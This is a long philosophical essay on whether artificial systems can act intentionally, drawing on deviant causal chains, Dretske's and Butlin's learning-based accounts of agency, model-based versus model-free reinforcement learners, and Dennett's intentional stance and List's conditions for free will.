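Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it happens, and that it is a mistake to look for the right causal history instead. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If the driver is content with its speed and direction, he may never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car so long as he is ready to intervene and able to do so fairly effectively. The climber cannot intervene once his hands go slack, so on Frankfurt's account he is not guiding their movement.

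Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when some mechanism would compensate for anything that interfered with its course. Much of what happens in a body is purposive in this sense without being anyone's action, such as the pupils' adjustment to changing light. Frankfurt therefore distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that can't be identified with the agent. His account of compensation applies to both, so it does not draw that distinction.

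A causal theorist can try to explain what makes guidance the agent's own. Kieran Setiya says that in a basic action the agent's desire causes the behaviour and also continues to guide it towards its object. Di Nucci prefers to explain guidance by the agent's abilities or dispositions, without requiring that a mental state with just the right content be the cause. He grants that actions have causes and that intentions may be among them, so the disagreement is narrower than Frankfurt's rejection of causal histories suggests. They still disagree about whether guidance counts as the agent's because it comes from an intention.

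Guidance also cannot extend all the way to the result. John Searle required the intention to remain effective throughout, but Keil replies that a rifleman can do nothing about a bullet once he has fired it, yet shooting someone is an ordinary way of killing intentionally. Frankfurt's view therefore works best for the climber case, and an account of the nephew case still needs something like a plan.

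### Why Davidson gave up

In 1963 Davidson expected that someone would find sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later he thought this was hopeless, because such conditions would amount to a strict law, and he held that no strict laws connect mental states with physical movements. A complete list of the conditions under which a desire and a belief lead to an intentional action, with no room for a deviant chain, would let us state that an action of a certain kind follows whenever those conditions hold. That law would not need to mention causes, since for Davidson "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance". But a list that used only words like "belief" and "desire" would always need a clause such as "other things being equal", and he thought the search for a precise law in physical terms would fail too.

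This argument rules out a list without exceptions, but not a rougher test that sorts most cases correctly. Sensitivity to content may be such a test.

Goldman had proposed leaving the matter to science, since it seemed unfair to expect philosophers to supply the neurophysiology. Keil replies that there is no natural difference between normal and deviant chains. A drug's side effects, for example, differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. Before physiologists can look for what deviant chains have in common, someone has to pick them out, which relies on judgements about what people did intentionally. Philosophers have still followed Goldman's approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that trace deviance to lapses of attention (Wayne Wu) or to failures in the fine-grained intentions that control particular movements (Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth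 Pacherie), but it reports no agreed solution.

Some critics conclude that the causal theory leaves out the agent. But abandoning causes might not remove the difficulty. Paul argues in *Deviant Formal Causation* that theories in Anscombe's tradition, which define intentional action through the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, face their own deviance problem.

### A robot and a game player

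Two invented cases show how the problem arises for machines. Both assume, for the sake of argument, that a machine's stored goals and predictions are desires and beliefs.

The climber's case has a parallel in a robot arm that is holding a block over a tray. The robot's planner stores the goal of getting the block into the tray, predicts that opening the gripper by three centimetres will achieve this, and writes a command to do so. The planning draws so much current that the supply voltage drops. Before the motor controller has read the command, the motor holding the gripper shut loses power, a spring pushes the gripper open, and the block falls into the tray.

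The other machine is a program steering a figure down a corridor towards a key. At each step it uses a model of the game to pick the move that the model predicts will bring the figure closer. Then a bug in the game, unconnected with the steering, puts the figure on the key. If the program does anything intentionally, it steered intentionally, but like the nephew it reached its goal by accident.

David Armstrong compared the climber to a computer whose internal processes have become disorganised. Keil objected that the climber's practical reasoning works perfectly well, and so does the robot's planning. One such accident doesn't show that a machine never acts, just as one failure of nerve doesn't show that a climber never acts. The case against machine agency would be stronger if all of a system's outputs came about this way.

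Peacocke and Bishop's condition applies fully to the robot. An engineer can change the commanded opening from three centimetres to one, hold the current draw fixed, and rerun the episode. The spring pushes the gripper fully open both times, whereas on a normal run the opening matches the command. The condition requires the robot's states to have content, but anyone who grants that the robot has beliefs and desires has already granted that. The finely graded nerves also have a counterpart. If planning a wider opening drew more current, and a bigger voltage drop let the spring open the gripper wider, the opening would match the command by accident. The engineer could detect this by wedging something in the gripper, because a working controller would push harder until the measured opening equalled the commanded one, and a failing power supply would not.

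Brand's condition is harder to apply to a robot. Between a command in memory and a moving gripper there are always wires, a controller and a motor driver, with no obvious point where the mental part ends and the bodily part begins. Requiring the command to travel along its designated path doesn't solve the problem, because a path is designated only by an engineer's intention, and a definition of intentional action can't rely on the engineer's intentions to explain the robot's. Mele's imaginary agents would be easy to build. A circuit that locked the gripper whenever the voltage dropped would prevent this accident, but it wouldn't explain why the accident was deviant in the robot that lacked the circuit.

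Frankfurt's account fits machines very well in one respect, because a feedback controller is ready to compensate when a movement goes off course. Like the coasting driver, it may make no corrections on a smooth run. But Frankfurt's distinction between guidance by an agent and guidance by a mere mechanism is no clearer for robots than for people. If the controller corrects the gripper while the planner's goal has no further influence, a mechanism guides the movement, as it does when the pupils of the eye dilate. Following Setiya, one could require that the goal keep influencing the movement, so that the robot would stop opening the gripper if someone moved the tray away.

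Schlosser's condition is the hardest to transfer. He relied on everyday psychology to decide which intermediate steps count. It recognises fright, but a voltage drop is more like a nerve impulse, which it does not recognise. At the level of goals and commands, the robot planned to open its gripper and the gripper opened, which looks like an ordinary action. Schlosser could answer that the content of the command did not explain the opening, since other commands would have had the same result. That is correct, but it depends on the same facts Peacocke and Bishop used, so the appeal to levels no longer adds anything.

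The requirement that behaviour match the plan is easy to apply to the game player, because its model predicts where the figure will be after each move and the fault puts the figure somewhere else. Keil's worry about gaps in plans has less force here, since a model of a small game might predict the entire next screen. But a flicker in the background would then also count as a departure from the plan, and someone would have to decide that it doesn't matter.

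Plan-matching can't be stated for a model-free player, because it has no plan and so no predicted route to compare with the actual one. At the end of its training, the two-route learner has an estimate of 9 for going Right at A. Suppose that when it goes Right, a fault skips B, ends the episode and gives a reward of 9. The error is 9 − 9 = 0, so the learner's estimates don't change. If the fault gives a reward of 10, the error is 1, which reflects the extra reward but not the strange route. If the same fault occurred throughout training, however, the estimates would come to reflect it, and it would be odd to keep calling the route deviant. This is one reason to make a system's learning history part of the right cause.

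### Detecting deviance and defining it

Engineers can routinely record the robot's voltage, restore a saved state, change one number in the command and watch what the gripper does. Researchers run comparable experiments on trained networks by altering their internal activity. These experiments can measure what Peacocke and Bishop could only imagine in the human case, since nobody can put the climber back on the rope with a different intention and see what his hands do.

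Access to a system's internal workings does not by itself show which causal chains are deviant. A complete record of the robot's accident includes the voltage drop, but does not mark it as a fault, because every event in the record obeys the laws of physics. The design documents would identify the drop as a fault, but only because they record what the designers wanted. Designers of a reward-trained network choose its overall structure and its training, but they do not specify the internal route from a stored goal to an output. A route that looks bizarre to an engineer may be the one that training reinforced because it worked.

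For a single robot, an engineer could write something close to the law that Davidson despaired of finding for people. Whenever the command has a certain pattern in memory, the supply stays above a certain voltage and nothing jams the gripper, the gripper opens by the commanded amount. But because this law is about voltages and memory cells, a differently built robot with the same goal would need a different one. Sensitivity to content applies to both robots and to the climber, so it is the better candidate for a definition. It still does not specify how closely the movement must follow the command, or over how wide a range of altered commands, and inspecting the robot's memory will not settle either question.

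## The case that learning from reward makes an agent

Fred Dretske's theory of action, set out in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later papers, offers an explanation of what went wrong when the robot dropped its block. As Butlin states the theory, an output is an action only if an internal state causes it through a route that learning established. In the robot's case, learning had not linked its plans to its failing power supply.

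Dretske adopted Davidson's thesis that reasons rationalise behaviour by causing it, according to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010). He wanted to know how the content of a belief, or what it is about, could affect what the belief causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and biologists may one day explain every contraction without mentioning drinks. A coin works a vending machine through its size and shape, not its monetary value, and if beliefs are like coins in this respect, their content does not explain behaviour.

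### What triggers behaviour and what sets it up

Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske called this the triggering cause. A visitor who knew all this would still wonder why anyone had wired a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led someone to wire it that way is the structuring cause, which explains why the bending strip opens the door instead of turning on the furnace. Dretske argued in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* that biological events trigger what we do, but facts about representation can be structuring causes of it.

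His model was a rat learning to press a lever for food when a light is on. At first, the light puts the rat into an internal state that doesn't make it press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, the state that accompanies the light gradually comes to cause the pressing. A state that accompanied noises in the corridor would not have come to cause it. The correlation between the state and the light therefore helps to explain why the state now makes the rat press the lever.

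Butlin puts Dretske's requirements for an action as three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

In Butlin's example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it palatable, and comes to eat red pellets selectively. Dretske would say that the state now has the function of indicating red pellets, and that being in it amounts to believing that red pellets are there. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains Dretske's account of desire: a desire for something is a tendency for connections between internal states and behavior to form when the behavior brings that thing about.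 The bird desires palatable food in the sense that it is disposed to repeat whatever brings it palatable food.

This account is event-causal because states and events in the bird cause the pecking, and the bird itself is not a further cause. The state's content is also supposed to be causally relevant, since what the state was correlated with is part of why it came to produce pecking.

Dretske used the learning requirement to exclude plants. The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour in midsummer, and botanists say the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's objection that the plant would change colour whether or not this attracted any pollinators. For an agent, Dretske wrote, "the thinking must explain the doing". Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or an engineer could have set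 up the same connection. A defender can answer that the bird was shaped by its own experience with pellets, whereas the plant inherited its connection and a thermostat got one from a designer. Butlin thinks there is more to say here, but grants Dretske the point.

Dretske himself concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. The argument doesn't apply to a network whose connections formed in response to feedback, though it may have applied to programs that people wrote line by line.

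Ludwig doubts that content explains anything in Dretske's theory. The bird's state acquires the function of indicating pellets only once it has come to control pecking, so that function can't explain how the state came to control pecking. The earlier correlation explains that. Someone might reply that citing the content is a way of citing the correlation, but Ludwig asks why we would then mention content at all. His objection leaves Dretske with the weaker claim that a relation between the bird's state and the world helps to explain the bird's behaviour. Even so, that relation has more of a role in explaining the behaviour than a coin's value has in explaining what a vending machine does.

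Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske's rat has an internal state that learning recruited to cause one movement, but this learning history would not explain why the same state later caused a different movement. Lockery and Stich similarly find that Dretske's account fits the known physiology of conditioning well but is a poor model of human belief.

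### The image classifier

Butlin thinks Dretske's theory also counts too many systems as agents. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that was trained by supervised learning to sort images into 1,000 categories. As training adjusts its connections, some pattern of internal activity comes to correlate with images of pandas, and because of that correlation, the pattern comes to cause the output "panda". AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal, and few people would call it an agent.

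One could argue that Dretske's account of desire excludes AlexNet, because the correct label arrives whatever the network outputs. That argument wouldn't exclude a program that learns from rewards its outputs bring about, such as one that picks advertisements, receives a reward whenever a visitor clicks, and has no influence over who visits next.

Butlin proposes instead that something is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something good later, as grinding coffee beans does. Learning is sensitive to this value if it is both influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs and has the function of promoting some specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

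AlexNet fails because its outputs have no effect on which image comes next. Even if they did, the network couldn't learn to exploit that effect, because its training compares each output only with the correct answer for the current image. The advertising program fails for the same reason.

The rat's task has the same structure as the advertising program's if the light comes on regardless of what the rat does and the food follows immediately. Butlin can still count the rat as an agent, because his condition concerns how a system learns, and rats can also learn sequences in which the reward comes late. Haas reports that the temporal-difference algorithm, which passes credit back along such sequences, closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals. It is less clear what Butlin should say about a Q-learning program trained only on one-step tasks. The program has a rule for crediting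 early steps with later rewards, but its tasks have never included any later rewards.

### Which learners qualify

Q-learning meets Butlin's condition in the two-route case, because the estimate at B raises the estimate for Right.

R-Max, a model-based method from 2002, produces the same behaviour in a different way. It keeps its model in two tables, one of next states and one of rewards. Before choosing, it looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the rewards along every possible sequence of actions and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Butlin counts R-Max as an agent too, because it learns the contents of its tables from experience and its search compares sequences rather than single actions.

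Monte Carlo control is a less obvious case. A system that uses it follows one policy for many episodes, records the total reward that came after each output in each state, and averages the results. It then shifts its policy towards the outputs with the highest averages and starts again. In the two-route case, a single trip to the right brings 0 and then 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the first estimate for Right is 9, whereas Q-learning's was still 0 after one episode. Monte Carlo control never uses an estimate for B or records where Right leads. Butlin still counts it as sufficient for agency, because where an output leads affects the total reward that follows it, and that total changes the policy.

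Butlin excludes most systems for solving bandit problems, in which the task is to find out which of several slot machine levers pays best. The situation is the same after every pull, so no pull can put the system in a better position for the next one.

Butlin also excludes pure planners, which search a model that a programmer has supplied. If someone typed the whole layout of the two-route task into such a program, it would go Right on its first attempt. It would be exploiting the fact that Right leads to B, but it wouldn't have learned this, and Butlin says such planners have little autonomy. R-Max could end up with the same tables and make the same calculation, but for Butlin only R-Max would be an agent, solely because it had learned its tables. He applies the same condition to language models that have learned only to predict text, and concludes that they are not agents.

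### Goals that come from history

Butlin uses a system's learning history to explain both whether it has a goal and what that goal is. Many philosophers of biology hold that the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping it. Training a network similarly preserves connections because of their effects. But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who avoids this problem by holding that only particular processes create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

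On this view, AlexNet's connections have functions, but AlexNet itself has no goal. Butlin attributes a goal to a whole system when we can explain its outputs by their tendency to bring more reward over a series of interactions. The two-route learner therefore has the goal of getting reward.

A system has a goal in this sense because of how it came to behave as it does, and the goal need not be a state inside the system that causes anything now. Butlin adds that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The standard theory, however, requires desire-like states that cause the behaviour. Someone could therefore accept everything Butlin says about the two-route learner's goal and still deny that the learner contains any desire, even for reward. His argument supports minimal agency, but it doesn't establish that the learner meets the standard theory's conditions.

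### Frozen systems, mimics and swampman

Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then freeze it, so that it keeps working but stops learning. Butlin holds that a frozen system is still an agent, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. For the same reason, a system that has only begun training is not yet fully an agent. The two-route learner's first move, when every estimate is 0, does not result from learning, and the learner becomes an agent gradually as learning explains more of its outputs. Butlin considered defining agents by their ability to learn, which would reverse both conclusions. He chose to start from actions because even an agent produces some outputs that are not actions.

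The mimic is a harder case. Suppose engineers record what the trained two-route learner does and use the record to train another network by supervised learning, with "Right" as the correct answer at A and "Up" at B. This mimic behaves exactly like the original, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training only matched answers to situations and took no account of where any output led. The 10 points at B help to explain why the mimic goes Right, but only because they shaped the system that supplied its training data. The mimic fails the fifth condition, because the sensitivity to consequences that explains its behaviour belonged to the original learner.

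Copying tests this reasoning, because engineers routinely run many copies of one trained network, most of them on machines that took no part in the training. It would be odd if only the original were an agent. Butlin could say that a copy inherits the connections that reward-based learning preserved, whereas the mimic inherits only answers. That distinction seems reasonable, but it implies that a system can have the right history without having been trained itself.

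Other philosophers object to requiring any history. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp might by chance produce an exact replica of him. This swampman would walk, talk and reach for a glass of water as Davidson did, but it would have learned nothing. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander among the philosophers whose theories the example threatens, because those theories all make the content of a state depend partly on its history. Ludwig makes a similar point with a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what this person did by citing reasons, and we would each explain our own behavior the same way if we learned that we were five minutes old.

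Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. He argues against the natural alternative of defining action by what happens in the system at the time, such as reasoning about what to do. Such an account would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, the Atari player, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

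But someone who cares about present causes could accept that result. Perhaps neither AlexNet nor DQN is an agent, and only systems that work out the consequences of their outputs before choosing are. Swampman would then be an agent as soon as he thought about where to find water, and R-Max and the pure planner would both count as agents too. This view would exclude Q-learning, though, along with any animal behaviour that works the same way.

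### Action for reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use forward search, as R-Max does, are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons", while other reinforcement learners still have agency, but only of a minimal kind. As Dung reports the argument, model-based learners represent which states follow which outputs and how valuable those states are. They therefore act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", which is what it means to act for reasons.

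*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the two kinds of information to knowing that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and knowing how desirable it is to be there. A learner might record that output 1 in state 3 has a 40% chance of leading to state 4, and separately that reaching state 4 earns 10 points. Without discounting, this possibility adds 4 points to the value of output 1. The first record resembles a belief about means, and the second resembles a desire. Together they show what made the output worth choosing, as the standard theory's second condition requires.

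Psychologists have tried to find out whether animals choose in this way. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they count behaviour as goal-directed rather than habitual if it reflects knowledge of the action's outcome and if the animal desires that outcome when it chooses.

*Investigating habits* describes how Adams tested for the difference. He trained animals to perform a simple task for food, such as pressing a lever, and then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the task, he gave them no food, so they could not learn afresh that pressing now had an unpleasant result. They could press less only by combining what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food elsewhere. Animals with a moderate amount of training did press less. Long practice can turn an action into a habit, and a purely habitual animal would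 carry on pressing.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson drew on experiments of this kind to argue in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will produce it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment could settle this. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson agreed, but insisted that such explanations must fail under some conditions. Otherwise people could also explain a sunflower's turning towards the sun by beliefs and desires.

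Heyes and Dickinson gave the example of a pigeon pecking at a small visual signal that has reliably come before food. Experimenters then make any peck cancel the food. The signal no longer predicts food, and the pigeon stops pecking. Once it stops, food arrives again, the signal predicts it again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal might believe that its response brings food if it gets food often enough, since chicks in a comparable experiment succeeded about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon resumes pecking because of food it received when it did not peck. If it pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, those trials should have weakened the belief.

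The pigeon example shows that behaviour can look purposeful until someone changes the link between it and its result. But pecking at a food signal probably belongs to what Haas describes as the Pavlovian system, which produces built-in responses to stimuli, so the example doesn't show that learned habits lack reasons.

A failed test can also mislead. Dickinson and Dawson found that making hungry rats thirsty changed how they worked for sugar solution, but only if the rats had previously tasted the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who left out this step might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution, when they had not yet learned what it was worth to a thirsty rat. *Hierarchical Action Control* likewise warns that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward, even though most theories are clear about what habits are.

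### When the payoff changes

The two-route learner illustrates the same distinction with simple numbers. After training, the model-free version estimates the value of Left at 1, Right at 9 and Up at 10, while the planner has a model of the same task. Suppose the payoff for Up then falls to 0, and the engineers let both systems learn this by starting ten episodes at B.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each visit halves the model-free learner's estimate for Up, so the estimate ends at about 0.01. If the planner revises its stored payoff at the same rate, it reaches the same figure. Neither system has visited A, so the model-free estimate for Right is still 9.

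The engineers then put both systems back at A. The planner calculates 1 for Left and 0.9 × 0.01, or almost nothing, for Right, so it turns Left at once. The model-free learner compares 1 with 9 and goes Right, towards a state where its own stored estimate says there is next to nothing to gain. On arriving at B, it corrects the estimate for Right by half the error, and it has to repeat this several times before it changes course:

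| Trips Right since the change | Estimate for Left | Estimate for Right | Next choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 1.13 | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 0.56 | Left |

If the engineers had frozen the learner before returning it to A, it would go Right every time. It would still be an agent on Butlin's 2022 view, because freezing it doesn't change its history.

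The planner's response also helps with Ludwig's objection that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. The planner's record that Right leads to B used to favour going Right, but now counts against going Right because the record combines with a different payoff. A single stored 9 can't have both effects. At least in this respect, the planner's states are therefore better candidates for beliefs and desires than anything in Dretske's rat.

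The model-free learner may still have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such learners can have a kind of intent that resembles System 1, or fast, automatic thinking. People also act intentionally out of habit. Someone who has just moved house may absent-mindedly drive to the old address, and is still driving intentionally. But this driver also wants to get home, and will turn round on noticing the mistake. A defender of intent in model-free learners would have to find something in the two-route learner that plays the same role as the driver's desire to get home. Large networks trained by model-free methods may also choose by planning, since researchers have found signs of planning inside some of them.

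### Whose reasons are they?

Dung accepts that model-based learners can have goal-directed control but denies that this amounts to acting for reasons. Dung holds that a reason for action must be a mental state that the agent owns and that causes the behaviour. Human brains constantly calculate the likely results of movements, using motor representations that the person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, these calculations might count as the person's reasons, and the behaviour they drive might count as intentional action. Dung tentatively suggests that owning a reason takes some ability to reflect on it.

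Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, similarly distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which they do it. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, your oversleeping is a reason why you missed it, but you didn't miss it for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings provide the structuring and triggering causes of its behaviour, and so reasons why it behaves as it does, but it doesn't follow that the robot acts for any of those reasons.

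Sandis's distinction works well against Dretske, since a history of rewards may explain an output without being anything the system took into account. It works less well against the planner. You made no choice that oversleeping could have figured in, whereas the planner's calculation includes the payoff at B, and changing that payoff changes what the planner does.

Dung's example of motor representations depends on a contrast between a person and one of the person's parts, since a calculation in the motor system is not among the person's beliefs and plans. The two-route planner has no larger set of beliefs and plans from which its calculation could be excluded. One could take this to mean either that the states belong to the planner, because they are all it has to act on, or that there is nobody there for them to belong to. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding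 by intentional action, so he and Dung disagree mainly about whether what a planner does is enough to satisfy the fifth condition.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives forward-looking models an even larger role than Butlin does. It proposes that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which represent what would happen if one took them. The proposal is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents. It calls the property "super-explanatory", a term philosophers use for a single feature that explains why members of a kind share so many other features. If the proposal is right, a system that only stores the numbers 1, 9 and 10 is not even a minimal agent, however much it has learned. The planner whose layout a programmer typed in would be a more promising candidate, because it can work out what would happen if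 it went Left, even though it has never been there.

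## The case that a well-predicted pattern of behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett thought we could credit a thing with beliefs and desires so long as doing so lets us predict its behaviour. On this view, we don't first have to settle how it learned, which is the focus of Butlin's test for agency, or what it can work out before it acts, which is the focus of the proposal about counterfactual models.

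Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a player might predict a chess computer's next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but be too slow to use during a game. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that the machine runs as designed, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. She is left with the intentional stance, in which she treats the computer as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, works out the most reasonable move for such a player, and expects the computer to make it.

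Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave rules for taking this stance. We ascribe to a system the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. We also ascribe the desires it ought to have, and then predict that it will pursue them given its beliefs. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

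Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains or predicts its behaviour well enough. Realism about mental states also requires a suitable internal state. Nicholas Shea draws a similar contrast between realist and instrumentalist accounts. Interpretationism makes it easier to count artificial systems as agents, since nobody has to find a desire inside the machine, and some philosophers have used it to argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, but leaves precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem.

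The stance can still fail, as it does with the model-free two-route learner. Once that learner has found that B no longer gives a reward, anyone taking the intentional stance would expect it to go Left, as the planner does, but it keeps going Right for a while. Dennett advises revising our view of what a system knows before doubting its rationality. That doesn't help here, because the learner's own estimate for B is already close to 0. We would predict its behaviour better by taking the design stance and calculating what its algorithm will do. The planner therefore has the better claim to beliefs and desires. Butlin reaches the same conclusion, but here we reach it from behaviour alone.

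### Real patterns and real causes

In 1971 Dennett wrote that his definition of intentional systems did not require them to really have beliefs and desires. He later called his view "instrumentalism" for a time. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard this label as a tactical error and said he had always been a sort of realist.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, sending a grid of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few strays, describing the bars and listing the strays takes fewer bits, so the bars are a real pattern.

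Dennett's larger example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A big enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, and so can play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule for cells alone would mean calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who saw that the arrangement was playing chess could instead predict the move by working out the best one for White. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save an enormous amount of work. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

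Davidson's view was fairly close to this. According to Dennett, he and Davidson both treated statements about beliefs as indirect measurements of how a brain and body are disposed to behave. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, contrast the two traditions because Davidson's reasons are causes of behaviour, whereas a reason in Dennett's sense is the best explanation someone could give of it. This contrast fits Davidson's 1963 argument better than it fits his view of what beliefs are.

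Dennett denied that beliefs and desires, as he understood them, were causally idle. Suppose a restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Dennett concluded that the belief the sign produces has a causal power, which anyone can test by varying the sign. Passing such a test requires more than being useful for prediction. A falling barometer is useful for predicting storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. So a state isn't a cause just because attributing it predicts behaviour well, though the predictions may suggest which experiments to run.

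Dennett's view that two rival patterns can be equally real is harder to reconcile with the standard theory. He imagined Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella differently and predicting her behaviour about equally well over the years. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute the error to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs and desires. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but switching between those scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

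If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about whether a desire to die caused Ella's death. Davidson's argument about Larry assumed that there is a fact about which desire caused him to go to Gus's. An interpretationist can reply that an experiment would usually show which desire it was. For example, we could tell Larry that Gus has run out of cream soda and see whether he still goes. The cause would then be indeterminate only where no such experiment could distinguish the two interpretations, which may be rare.

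*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes the stricter criterion that a short program must be able to compute the interpretation. This would exclude interpretations that already contain the whole pattern they are supposed to find in the system. For instance, a codebook could pair each successive state of a rock with a move in a famous chess game, but the codebook would have to contain the whole game.

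### List's three conditions

Christian List keeps Dennett's method but changes what it establishes. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, able to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
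3. It has causal control, meaning that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List argues that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second, because explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires means treating the agent as choosing among options. A computer's exact physical state may fix what it does next, but a description in terms of its goals and information can leave several options open. List thinks this level of description is the one that matters for choice.

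Dennett sometimes said that whatever the intentional stance predicts well is an intentional system by definition. List instead treats the stance's success as evidence of agency. A driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Similarly, physicists take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists. On List's view, an observer can be wrong to call something an agent even when doing so is convenient.

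The third condition brings List close to the event-causal account. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted that way without that state, but would still have done so with it in slightly different circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause. The exact state of his neurons is not, because he would have raised his arm even if a few of them had fired differently.

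A system that meets all three of List's conditions has beliefs and desires that make sense of its behaviour and also cause it, so it meets the first three conditions of the standard theory. Whether it meets the fourth, that the states cause the behaviour in the right way, depends on how one interprets "control". In the robot example, the robot's planning caused a drop in voltage that made its gripper spring open and release the block. The robot would not have planned without its goal, so the gripper would have stayed shut, and the voltage would drop again if the robot had the same goal in similar circumstances. The goal therefore counts as a difference-making cause, although the robot did not release the block intentionally.

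List also states the condition using control variables, which are quantities whose changes produce systematic changes in an outcome. The robot fails this version because its gripper springs fully open whatever the command. List presents the two versions as similar, but only the second excludes the accident. It does so for the same reason as Peacocke and Bishop's requirement that movement depend on the content of an intention.

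### Thermostats and chess programs

In 1981 Dennett applied the intentional stance to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He also applied it to clams, and even to lightning, which an electrician had told him could be tricked into taking a second-best path to the ground. If all of these have beliefs, saying that a language model has them tells us very little.

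One reply is in Dennett's 1971 paper, where he expected the intentional stance to be useful only when prediction from the design or physical stance is impractical. A thermostat is easy to predict from its design. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a requirement of unity. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to these episodes but absent from the rest of its behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food unifies them. With a thermostat, a single mechanism already covers all the cases, so saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees adds no unity.

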